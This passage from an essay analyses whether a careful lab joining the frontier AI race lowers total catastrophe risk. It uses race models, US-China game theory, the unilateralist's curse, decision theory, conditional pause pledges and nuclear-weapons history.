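With *q* = 0.5, *c* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, the break-even point is *r′* = 0.7. If competition raises the rival's risk to 0.6, the total is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45, and entry helps. If it raises the rival's risk to 0.75, the total is 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525, and entry does harm, even though the careful company is much safer than its rival.

Comparing *c* with *r* shows only whether the new lab is safer than the old one. The other numbers also affect the risk, and the table shows how much. Each row changes the version of the example in which *r′* is 0.6. Without the newcomer, the risk is 0.5.

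| Change to the example | Total risk after entry |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| The careful company has a 20% chance of winning | 0.54 |
| Racing raises the careful company's own risk to 0.4 | 0.50 |
| The rival does not speed up (*r′* = 0.5) | 0.40 |
| The rival copies some of the newcomer's precautions (*r′* = 0.4) | 0.35 |

A careful company that nearly always loses does little except put pressure on the others. It can improve its chance of winning by moving resources from safety to capabilities, but that raises *c*. The last row is the best case for a lab like Anthropic. It depends on whether rivals copy the lab, which has to be checked against the historical record.

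Few labs face a single unchallenged rival. When a company considers joining a race, *r* is the risk from that race if the company stays out, and *r′* is the average risk from the other labs if it joins. In a crowded field, the newcomer probably changes the others' behaviour less, but it is less likely to win.

The condition assumes that only the winner's system matters. If both companies eventually ran systems that could each cause a catastrophe independently, the total risk in the first row would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72%, and entry would be a serious mistake. A careful winner helps only if its success protects everyone from the next company's system. The condition also leaves out time. A race may bring the dangerous system forward by years, leaving less time for alignment research and raising the risk from every lab.

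### How hard a newcomer pushes the others

Outsiders know less about *r′* than about any other number in the condition. Economists and philosophers have built several models of it, which are more useful for estimating the direction of the effect than its size.

The oldest of them is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster. Teams also have a degree of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

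If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore choose less safety when there are more of them or when enmity (*e*) is higher. They choose more safety when *μ* is higher, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2.

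| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when no team knows where it stands. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Without that knowledge, it has to guard against causing a disaster itself, because it might be ahead.

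Adding teams raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. But the risk is already small there, so the exception is little help to someone who thinks the current race is very dangerous.

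The teams in this model all have the same values, and each chooses the level of safety that is best for it given the competition. With *μ* and enmity both at 1, two teams who know nothing have a 50% risk, and adding a third team like them raises it to 67%. If the third team instead insists on a safety level of 0.83 while the other two settle at 0.33, its handicap is so large that it wins only about 4% of the time, and the total risk is about 65%. The other teams might react differently to a rival they knew to be slow, but in a race that rewards cutting corners, being more careful lowers a team's chance of winning.

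More recent work mostly agrees about how the number of firms affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed and raises the risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the selfish version of the pragmatic argument, and in the model it is rational for each firm but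 makes the outcome worse for everyone.

The same study also offers some support for a careful entrant. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. A government project that puts safety before speed could have a similar effect, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. In the entry condition, a credibly slow competitor lowers *r′*. A private lab would have difficulty making its commitment credible, since it has to keep raising money from investors who want it to win.

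In an earlier model by one of the three, Polborn (2025), extra players make everyone less reckless, contrary to the later study. But care achieves less in this model, because all players end up at the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. If the AI race works like that, a careful lab's values would barely show in what it does.

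*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same share for all three, it lasts 69 months and the risk is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. When a single lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

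This supports premise 1 to some extent, since one lab's restraint doesn't stop the others. But if the model is roughly right, the gap between 75% and 4% also means that a common rule is worth far more than one careful lab in the race. The companies haven't agreed to such a rule. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties, and in the model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from hurrying.

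The models differ most on the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes teams less safe. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The difference is that Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Frontier labs release models every few weeks and study their rivals' releases closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic. If so, a lab that wants the others to slow down should be open about how capable its internal models are, even if that shrinks its lead somewhat.

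### Whether China would build it anyway

The same games apply to countries, and two models from the research organisation RAND deal with the United States and China directly. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the shared danger (here a loss, not a probability). The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

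(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other holds back. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, that gain is 20. If the harm from the shared danger is greater than 20, the game becomes a stag hunt, and both countries can stably keep to the normal pace.

In the model, one of the two countries will build AGI, but even two countries that are certain to continue can have good reason to go slowly. So even if China would build AGI anyway, it doesn't follow that America must build it as fast as possible. But if one country accelerates, the other's best reply in both versions of the game is to accelerate too, partly because the model assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limits, along with the assumption that both governments see the risks in the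 same way. They conclude that cooperation would need a way for each side to verify what the other is doing.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a more pessimistic game, in which the two countries can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. "Wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes each make things worse when added to the game. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulated risk of a disaster that would hit both sides.

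Martin and Kelly, who think restraint is already rational for both states, also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the two countries could have the confidence that a stag hunt requires. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, and stress how much AI could amplify a state's power. In the RAND model, a bigger prize means a bigger *A* − *B*, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. The economist Jason Furman would put the prize lower. He expects being first to matter only in some areas, and sees the risk of AI going rogue as a shared problem, according to Sweet (2026) in *Who'll win AI race?*

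How China's leaders see these payoffs matters more than how American economists do, and the evidence is mixed. Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi Jinping's meeting with Trump in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Xi has also mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, though outsiders can't easily tell how much that means. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump should approach AI talks with China* puts China eight months behind the United States and says Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind, not about what terrorists might do with a dangerous model.

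If that is right, China would probably not stop just because an American company did. But a country that races because it fears falling behind is partly reacting to the leader, so a faster American programme gives it a reason to hurry, which raises *r′*. That fear also suggests that China might accept some limits. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use threats to get a mutual one. On this view, whether China would build the technology anyway depends partly on what America offers and threatens.

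Limits on computing power affect the premise in two opposite ways. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American controls on advanced chips to the ideas that governments can steer AI by restricting hardware and that the United States should exploit the "choke points" it holds in technology. To the extent that the controls work, China would take longer to build a superintelligence if America paused alone, so a pause would be less dangerous. But by widening America's lead, the controls may also give China less reason to sign an agreement. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from the history of nuclear weapons that credible talks on control must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is.

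Under the entry condition, the China argument depends mostly on how careful American labs are when they hurry. Suppose China alone would have a 50% risk of catastrophe, and American labs have an 80% chance of winning, with a 30% risk if they do. American participation then lowers the total risk even if competition makes catastrophe certain when China wins, since 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. But if the race pushes the American labs' own risk up to 50%, their participation no longer lowers the total, and any extra haste in China makes it higher than if America had stayed out. An eight-month lead gives American labs some time to be careful, provided they don't use it to race each other.

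## Ask what happens if everyone reasons this way

A lab that applies the entry condition has to estimate how careful it is compared with its rivals, and its rivals can make the same comparison. The symmetry problem is that staff at several labs can each reason correctly from their beliefs and conclude that their lab is the careful one, though they can't all be right.

Some of the people who reason this way may still be right. Suppose four labs are equally likely to build a superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% depending on which one does. The average risk is 35%. If one lab leaves, the other three share its chances equally. Without the 20% lab the average rises to 40%, and without the 30% lab it rises to about 37%. Without the 40% lab it falls to about 33%, and without the 50% lab it falls to 30%. So two of the four labs make the race safer by taking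 part, ignoring any effect they have on its speed. Staff at the 40% lab are right that a worse lab exists, but if theirs left, two-thirds of its chance of being first would go to safer labs.

Feeling confident that you work at one of the better labs is weak evidence that you do. Suppose 90% of staff at the two safer labs think their lab is safer than average, and so do 80% of staff at the other two. Someone who starts out 50% confident that they work at a safer lab should move only to 53% after noticing that they share this belief. Better evidence would be something that staff at a careless lab couldn't point to, such as a launch that their employer delayed even though the delay hurt its business.

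In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues that two plans that sound very different are functionally almost identical, since both rest on the reasoning that we are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. One is an American tech entrepreneur's openly domineering plan. The other is Scott Alexander's fallback plan, in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use the lead to work on safety, and release their AI at the last possible moment. Alexander replied, as quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace 2026), that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. This is a real difference, because a lab that races only as a last resort would accept a deal, although its rivals mostly see it racing.

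Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy doesn't depend on the careful lab winning, because one company's good practices can spread to the others in a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If every lab did this, every lab would get safer, so the strategy would still work if everyone adopted it. But Amodei also writes that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If every lab decides that it must lead in order to improve the others, they will be racing each other as before. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence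 as well as to better practices.

### The unilateralist's curse

The wrong labs can enter a race even if every founder is honest and public-spirited. When any of several well-meaning groups can act alone, the group that most overrates the action is the most likely to take it. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

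Suppose an action's true value is −1, so nobody should take it. Five groups estimate its value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each group acts if it estimates the value to be above zero, which requires an error above +1 and has a 16% chance of happening. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the chance that at least one acts is 58%. On average, the most optimistic group estimates the value at about +0.16.

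| Change to the example | Chance that the action happens |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| There are ten groups | 82% |
| Half of the variance in the errors is common to all five groups | 41% |
| Every group overrates its own project by 0.5 | 84% |
| The groups act only if a majority is in favor | 3% |
| The groups act only if the average of their estimates is positive | 1% |

The last two rows show the benefit of pooling judgements. Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that groups in this position should talk to each other or defer to a procedure such as a vote. A group that can do neither should correct its own estimate, because if it is the only one that wants to act, it has probably made the largest error. In the example, each group would have to act only on estimates above about +0.8, instead of above 0, to bring the overall chance back down to 16%. Giving every group a veto would go too far,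 because it would block the action 58% of the time even if the action were truly worth +1.

Founding a lab resembles this because any team with enough money can do it, everyone bears the risk, and the people who considered it and decided against it are easy to overlook. The curse also partly explains Yudkowsky and Soares's observation that founders are optimists, without assuming that optimists are more ambitious. Founders who know that equally well-informed people declined to start a lab should count those refusals as evidence against starting one.

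The example also differs from the situation of AI labs in other ways. Founders of AI labs have read the same books and often worked together, so their errors are far from independent. They also disagree about values, such as how much risk is acceptable for the sake of curing diseases, and averaging their estimates doesn't settle that. Most importantly, in the example a single act does all the harm, whoever commits it. That describes the lab that starts a race better than the fifth lab to join it. A later founder faces a race that already exists, and might really be more careful than the others.

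The curse is a bigger problem for stopping, because a race ends only when every lab stops. If stopping is truly worth +1 and five labs estimate its value with the same errors as before, each has an 84% chance of judging it worthwhile, but the chance that all five do is only 42%.

### Choosing for everyone who thinks alike

Decision theorists disagree about whether people at several labs should act differently if they are all reasoning in the same way. People who make the pragmatic argument implicitly take a side in this disagreement.

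Under causal decision theory, people should compare what each of their options would cause. An engineer who quits Anthropic does not cause anyone at OpenAI to quit, so the engineer should take other people's choices as given and choose the best response to them. The pragmatic argument follows this reasoning at every level, from the engineer to the country.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter rejected this view in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. He had asked twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma against one another, each making a single choice without discussion. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors would get $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Hofstadter argued that twenty rational people with the same problem would all reach the same answer, so either everyone would cooperate and earn $57 each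 from their nineteen pairings, or everyone would defect and earn $19 each. He called people who cooperate for this reason superrational. But fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed a more general theory, functional decision theory, in a 2017 paper. On this theory, a choice is the output of a decision procedure, and a person should pick the output that has the best results wherever that procedure is running. The theory recommends cooperating with an exact copy of yourself, because the copy will do whatever you do, but defecting against an opponent who always defects. Its advice therefore depends on how many other people's choices correlate with yours.

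A causal decision theorist replies that whatever your copy does, you would get more by defecting. That is true, but two copies who reason this way get $1 each instead of $3. MacAskill raised a more practical objection in a 2019 critique, arguing that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes are running the same procedure. This matters a lot for two researchers at different labs, with different salaries, friends and estimates of the risk, though it hardly matters for an exact copy.

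In 2025, an Anthropic employee applied this reasoning to their own job in a comment on an online post. The employee supported a global moratorium but thought their capabilities work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic in particular more influence. They said they would probably quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of people at other labs felt similarly and they weren't up against "defect-bot", a program that always defects. But they did not think any sizeable group elsewhere was deciding in anything like the same way.

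The employee's reasoning assumes that other people share the worry and that they respond to it in the same way. The second assumption is harder to establish, but the employee may not need to be very sure of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each worried person who stays adds 1 point of safety, and that a walkout by at least 200 people would add 1,000 points. The employee doesn't know whether the group of people who decide as they do, including themselves, numbers 20 or 300. If all 300 quit, the world gains 1,000 − 300 = 700 points. If there are only 20 and they all quit, it loses 20. Under functional decision theory, quitting is the better choice if the chance of the larger group is above 20/720, or about 3%. But if the walkout were worth only 310 points, that chance would have to exceed about 67%. For a causal decision theorist, the size of the group is irrelevant unless the employee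 would be the 200th person to leave.

We have more evidence about the first condition than we did in 2025. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories of the July 2026 statement on pacing came from all four companies and included senior executives. So quite a lot of people elsewhere feel similarly, at least about the speed. But the statement asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, and signing it did not commit anyone to quit, whatever others did.

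The second condition probably can't be met while people hide their views. Imagine 300 researchers who would each quit if they knew that 200 others would. Most keep quiet, because speaking up alone could annoy their managers and achieve nothing. Each of them therefore knows of only a handful of others, concludes that the group is too small, and stays. Functional decision theory doesn't solve this, because the procedure they all follow leads them to stay unless they know how many others would quit.

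### Promises that depend on what others do

A conditional commitment, a promise to act only if named others do the same, can solve this problem without settling the philosophical dispute. If 200 people sign a pledge that takes effect at the 200th signature, each signature helps cause the walkout, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to sign. If too few people sign, the signers keep their jobs, although their employer may find out that they signed.

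A May 2026 proposal, *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, describes such a scheme. The first step would be to survey lab researchers about the circumstances under which they would act on their concerns, which earlier surveys of their beliefs left out. If the answers were promising, a conditional pledge to walk out would follow. The survey would be useful even if the pledge never took effect, because it would show what stops people from acting. It is unclear whether Western researchers would sign if the scheme left out the Chinese labs.

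Companies could make similar promises, and there are far fewer of them. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an 80,000 Hours podcast that Reed recorded in June 2026, Irving said a slowdown might need the agreement of fewer than ten people, mainly lab chief executives and a few national leaders. Irving once warned DeepMind that it was falling behind on language models and has since been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. He complained that the chief executives "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

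The difficulty is that two labs can each promise to stop if the other does, and then both carry on. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, published in November, proposes that one lab should go first:

- The lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too.
- It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits every company.
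- It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them.
- It invites other companies and countries to help adapt and strengthen the definition over time.
- If the pause does not lead others to pause, training resumes.

A company risks much less by pausing this way than by stopping for good. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% risk, a company that stopped gained 10 points if its rival stopped too and lost 8 if not, so it had to be at least 44% confident that its rival would stop. If it loses only 2 points when a pause fails and lapses, it needs to be only 2/12, or 17%, confident. A lab that gives up several weeks of training also gives its rival some reason to trust it, and a lack of trust leads to disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's first model. But the plan has little effect on a lab that really is reckless, which could keep building and wait for the pause to end.

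Irving disputes that a company would agree to "we will stop if they do" more readily than to "we will stop first", though many people would expect it to. A company that makes the conditional promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would react, and he doesn't think companies tend to act on such evidence. If a rival announces a pause but keeps running small experiments and improving its finished models, the company has to decide whether its condition has been met, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. Stopping first is a simpler decision, but Irving's plan only postpones the problem, since the lab still has to judge whether anyone has followed it.

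The vagueness of the term "pacing" makes this worse. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that pacing AI has become a popular idea although no one knows what it means or how to do it. Labs can easily agree to pace the frontier if each can decide what that involves.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Anthropic committed on its own to only the first of the three steps in Amodei's September essay, access for outside evaluators. The limits on speed depend on the other two, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. This partly answers Irving's objection, because a lab could rely on the evaluators' reports instead of guessing what its rivals were doing.

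The other American lab heads responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed the essay on the day it appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said of the independent evaluators that "we will do the same", while Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (both quoted in Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Hassabis thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

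These replies weaken the claim that every rival will defect no matter what the others do. But they were easy to make, since only Altman's promise about evaluators commits anyone to do anything, and none of the three offered to slow down by a stated amount.

Others were hostile. Trump said that pacing would give China an advantage, and two days after the essay appeared, he called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Beijing denounced it as fearmongering and part of a "Cold War playbook", according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). The head of Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs, argued for running "as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Amodei's second and third steps needed government support, so Trump's reaction probably mattered more than Musk's.

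Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. That gives the other labs a reason to refuse, though it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. If all the labs slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. A lab that is behind would rather get ahead first, and the lab it overtook would then have the same complaint. The laggards will therefore agree only if they value an agreement more than the chance of overtaking, which is likely only if they also think the danger is high.

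By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

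The six-week delay is better evidence of restraint than any of the September replies, because it required a sacrifice. It also shows that a leading lab can survive a short pause, which makes Irving's plan look more practical. But Anthropic delayed mainly to get its own work right, not to draw a matching delay from OpenAI or Google. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

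The 14-day wait probably slows research only slightly. A lab that trained such a model every three months would be without its newest model about 15% of the time, while research with older models continued. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider lags measured in months and caps on the share of computing power a lab may spend on capabilities research. They think the caps are about as good as the lags or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two.

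### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

Conditional promises would be easier to keep if the labs had a common measure of how fast each was moving. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using pretraining loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

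loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Better models have a lower loss.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022), although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stands. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A rival relying on OpenAI's public statements could have missed a change of that size. Publishing the figures might also lead rivals to hurry, but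 in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, restraint is hard because progress is hidden.

With such a measure, a lab could promise not to train a model below a certain loss before a certain date, provided that its rivals kept to the same limit. This condition is much clearer than "if the others slow down". A limit on loss would also cover gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but prefers it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

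Loss describes a model at the end of pretraining, so it leaves out later training and the ways agents work together, which were central to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also measured it on a private sample of its own code. Other labs can't test their models on that sample unless OpenAI shares it. If OpenAI did, they could train on it and make their scores meaningless. Labs also divide text into pieces differently, so they would have to compare loss per character instead of per piece.

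Outside evaluators with access to several labs could deal with much of this by testing every lab's models on a secret set of texts. Altman's promise to let such evaluators in therefore matters more for a conditional pause than his agreement that the industry should slow down.

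## Check how the argument has fared before

One way to judge whether a lab would keep a promise to slow down is to check whether it kept earlier promises. The pragmatic argument is also older than the labs, since physicists used it to justify working on nuclear weapons. In each case, it helps to ask whether the feared rival was real, whether people stopped once that reason no longer applied, whether the careful party stayed careful, and whether its entry brought in others.

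| Case | Was the rival real? | Did people stop when the reason lapsed? | Did the careful party stay careful? | Did others join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942 | One physicist did | The scientists had little say over its use | The Soviet Union |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | It lasted about forty years | Bethe mostly did | The Soviet Union had already started |
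| OpenAI | Yes, but Google was slower to release chatbots | It has not clearly lapsed | Less than it promised | Anthropic, xAI and others |
| Anthropic | Yes, but its rivals now share some of its worries | It has not clearly lapsed | Partly | It pushed existing labs more than it created new ones |

Four cases are too few to give a success rate. They are more useful for showing which premises failed, and when.

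### The atomic bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could release enormous power. His first reflex was to put the idea out of his mind, according to a passage quoted in The Independent. He feared that someone would build a bomb, but it did not occur to him that he would. He changed his mind, he wrote in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), because he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant anyone to use it, even against Germany. In early 1944 he joined the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

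This argument is narrower than the one most AI researchers make. It justifies the work only while Germany might get a bomb, so evidence about Germany could defeat it.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only months earlier. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, but the Allies didn't know that. Rotblat doubted from the start that his presence was justified, as he recalls in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, but he kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut.

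In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, wrote in a 1947 book that he told an officer this was wonderful news, since America would not have to use its own bomb. The officer answered that if America had such a weapon, it would use it.

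Rotblat resigned as soon as he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and went back to England. He had also heard an American general remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He may have been the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the disarmament movement he later helped to found, security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying. His belongings disappeared on the train home, and he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

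By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, everyone at Los Alamos knew the original reason no longer applied. Rotblat wrote in *The early days of Pugwash* (Physics Today) that they stayed largely out of inertia. They had gone so far that they were eager to see the result, and some also hoped the bomb would quickly end the war with Japan. In his 1985 article, he named scientific curiosity as the most common reason for staying, and added that some agreed the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

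Other scientists stayed and tried to influence what happened next. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck sent the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, a report that argued against a surprise attack on Japan. America bombed Hiroshima two months later. The Franck Report came from careful people who had helped to build the bomb, but their care had no visible effect on the bomb's first use.

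The project also brought in a new rival. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, which he took as a sign that they were working on a bomb. Soviet spies confirmed that they were. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos and passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied closely for their first test in 1949. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but it hurried because of the American project and took much of the design from it.

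None of this shows Rotblat was wrong to join. If Germany had even a modest chance of building a bomb, the Allies had a strong case for getting one first. The argument failed later, when the facts changed and almost nobody acted on the change.

### The hydrogen bomb

Hans Bethe led the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos during the war. In 1949, after the first Soviet test, Edward Teller asked him to come back and help design a hydrogen bomb. Bethe refused after a friend persuaded him that even the winner of a war with such weapons would lose what it was fighting for. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Days later, Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly urged the United States to promise never to use the bomb first.

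The Korean War began that June, and Bethe began advising Los Alamos in the summer. He testified in 1954 that he had hoped to prove a hydrogen bomb impossible, which would have ended the Soviet programme as well as the American one. But in early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and Bethe spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos helping develop it. The first device, tested that November, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

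In a 1968 profile in the New York Times Magazine, Bethe gave the pragmatic argument almost word for word: "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would". He had also thought he might still be a force for disarmament if he were around Los Alamos. He said this had seemed logical, but he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist".

This time the rival was real. A Soviet team that included Andrei Sakharov had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, well before Truman's decision, and tested a design comparable to Teller and Ulam's in November 1955. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen any American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. So premise 1 was very probably true of the two countries, but it was less clearly true of Bethe, who was one of the best theoretical physicists alive and therefore hard to replace.

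In a history he wrote in 1954, which Los Alamos published in 1982, Bethe still called the hydrogen bomb a calamity and thought America should first have explored an agreement with the Soviets. But he thought a country already in a race had to try to win it. He therefore did not blame himself for taking part, though he blamed the government for starting the race without trying to prevent it.

Agreement remained possible for a while after the race began. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, urged the government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and seek a ban on such tests. A country couldn't be sure it had a hydrogen bomb without testing one, so a ban on tests would have been fairly easy to check. The government went ahead anyway. The Soviets took three years to match the result, so a few months' delay would have done America little harm.

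Bethe did stay careful. He advised President Eisenhower, and his technical work helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. His standing as a weapons designer probably made officials more willing to listen. In 1995, after the Cold War ended, he called on scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons. His case is the best historical evidence that a worried person can do good from inside, although most of that good came years after he helped build the bomb.

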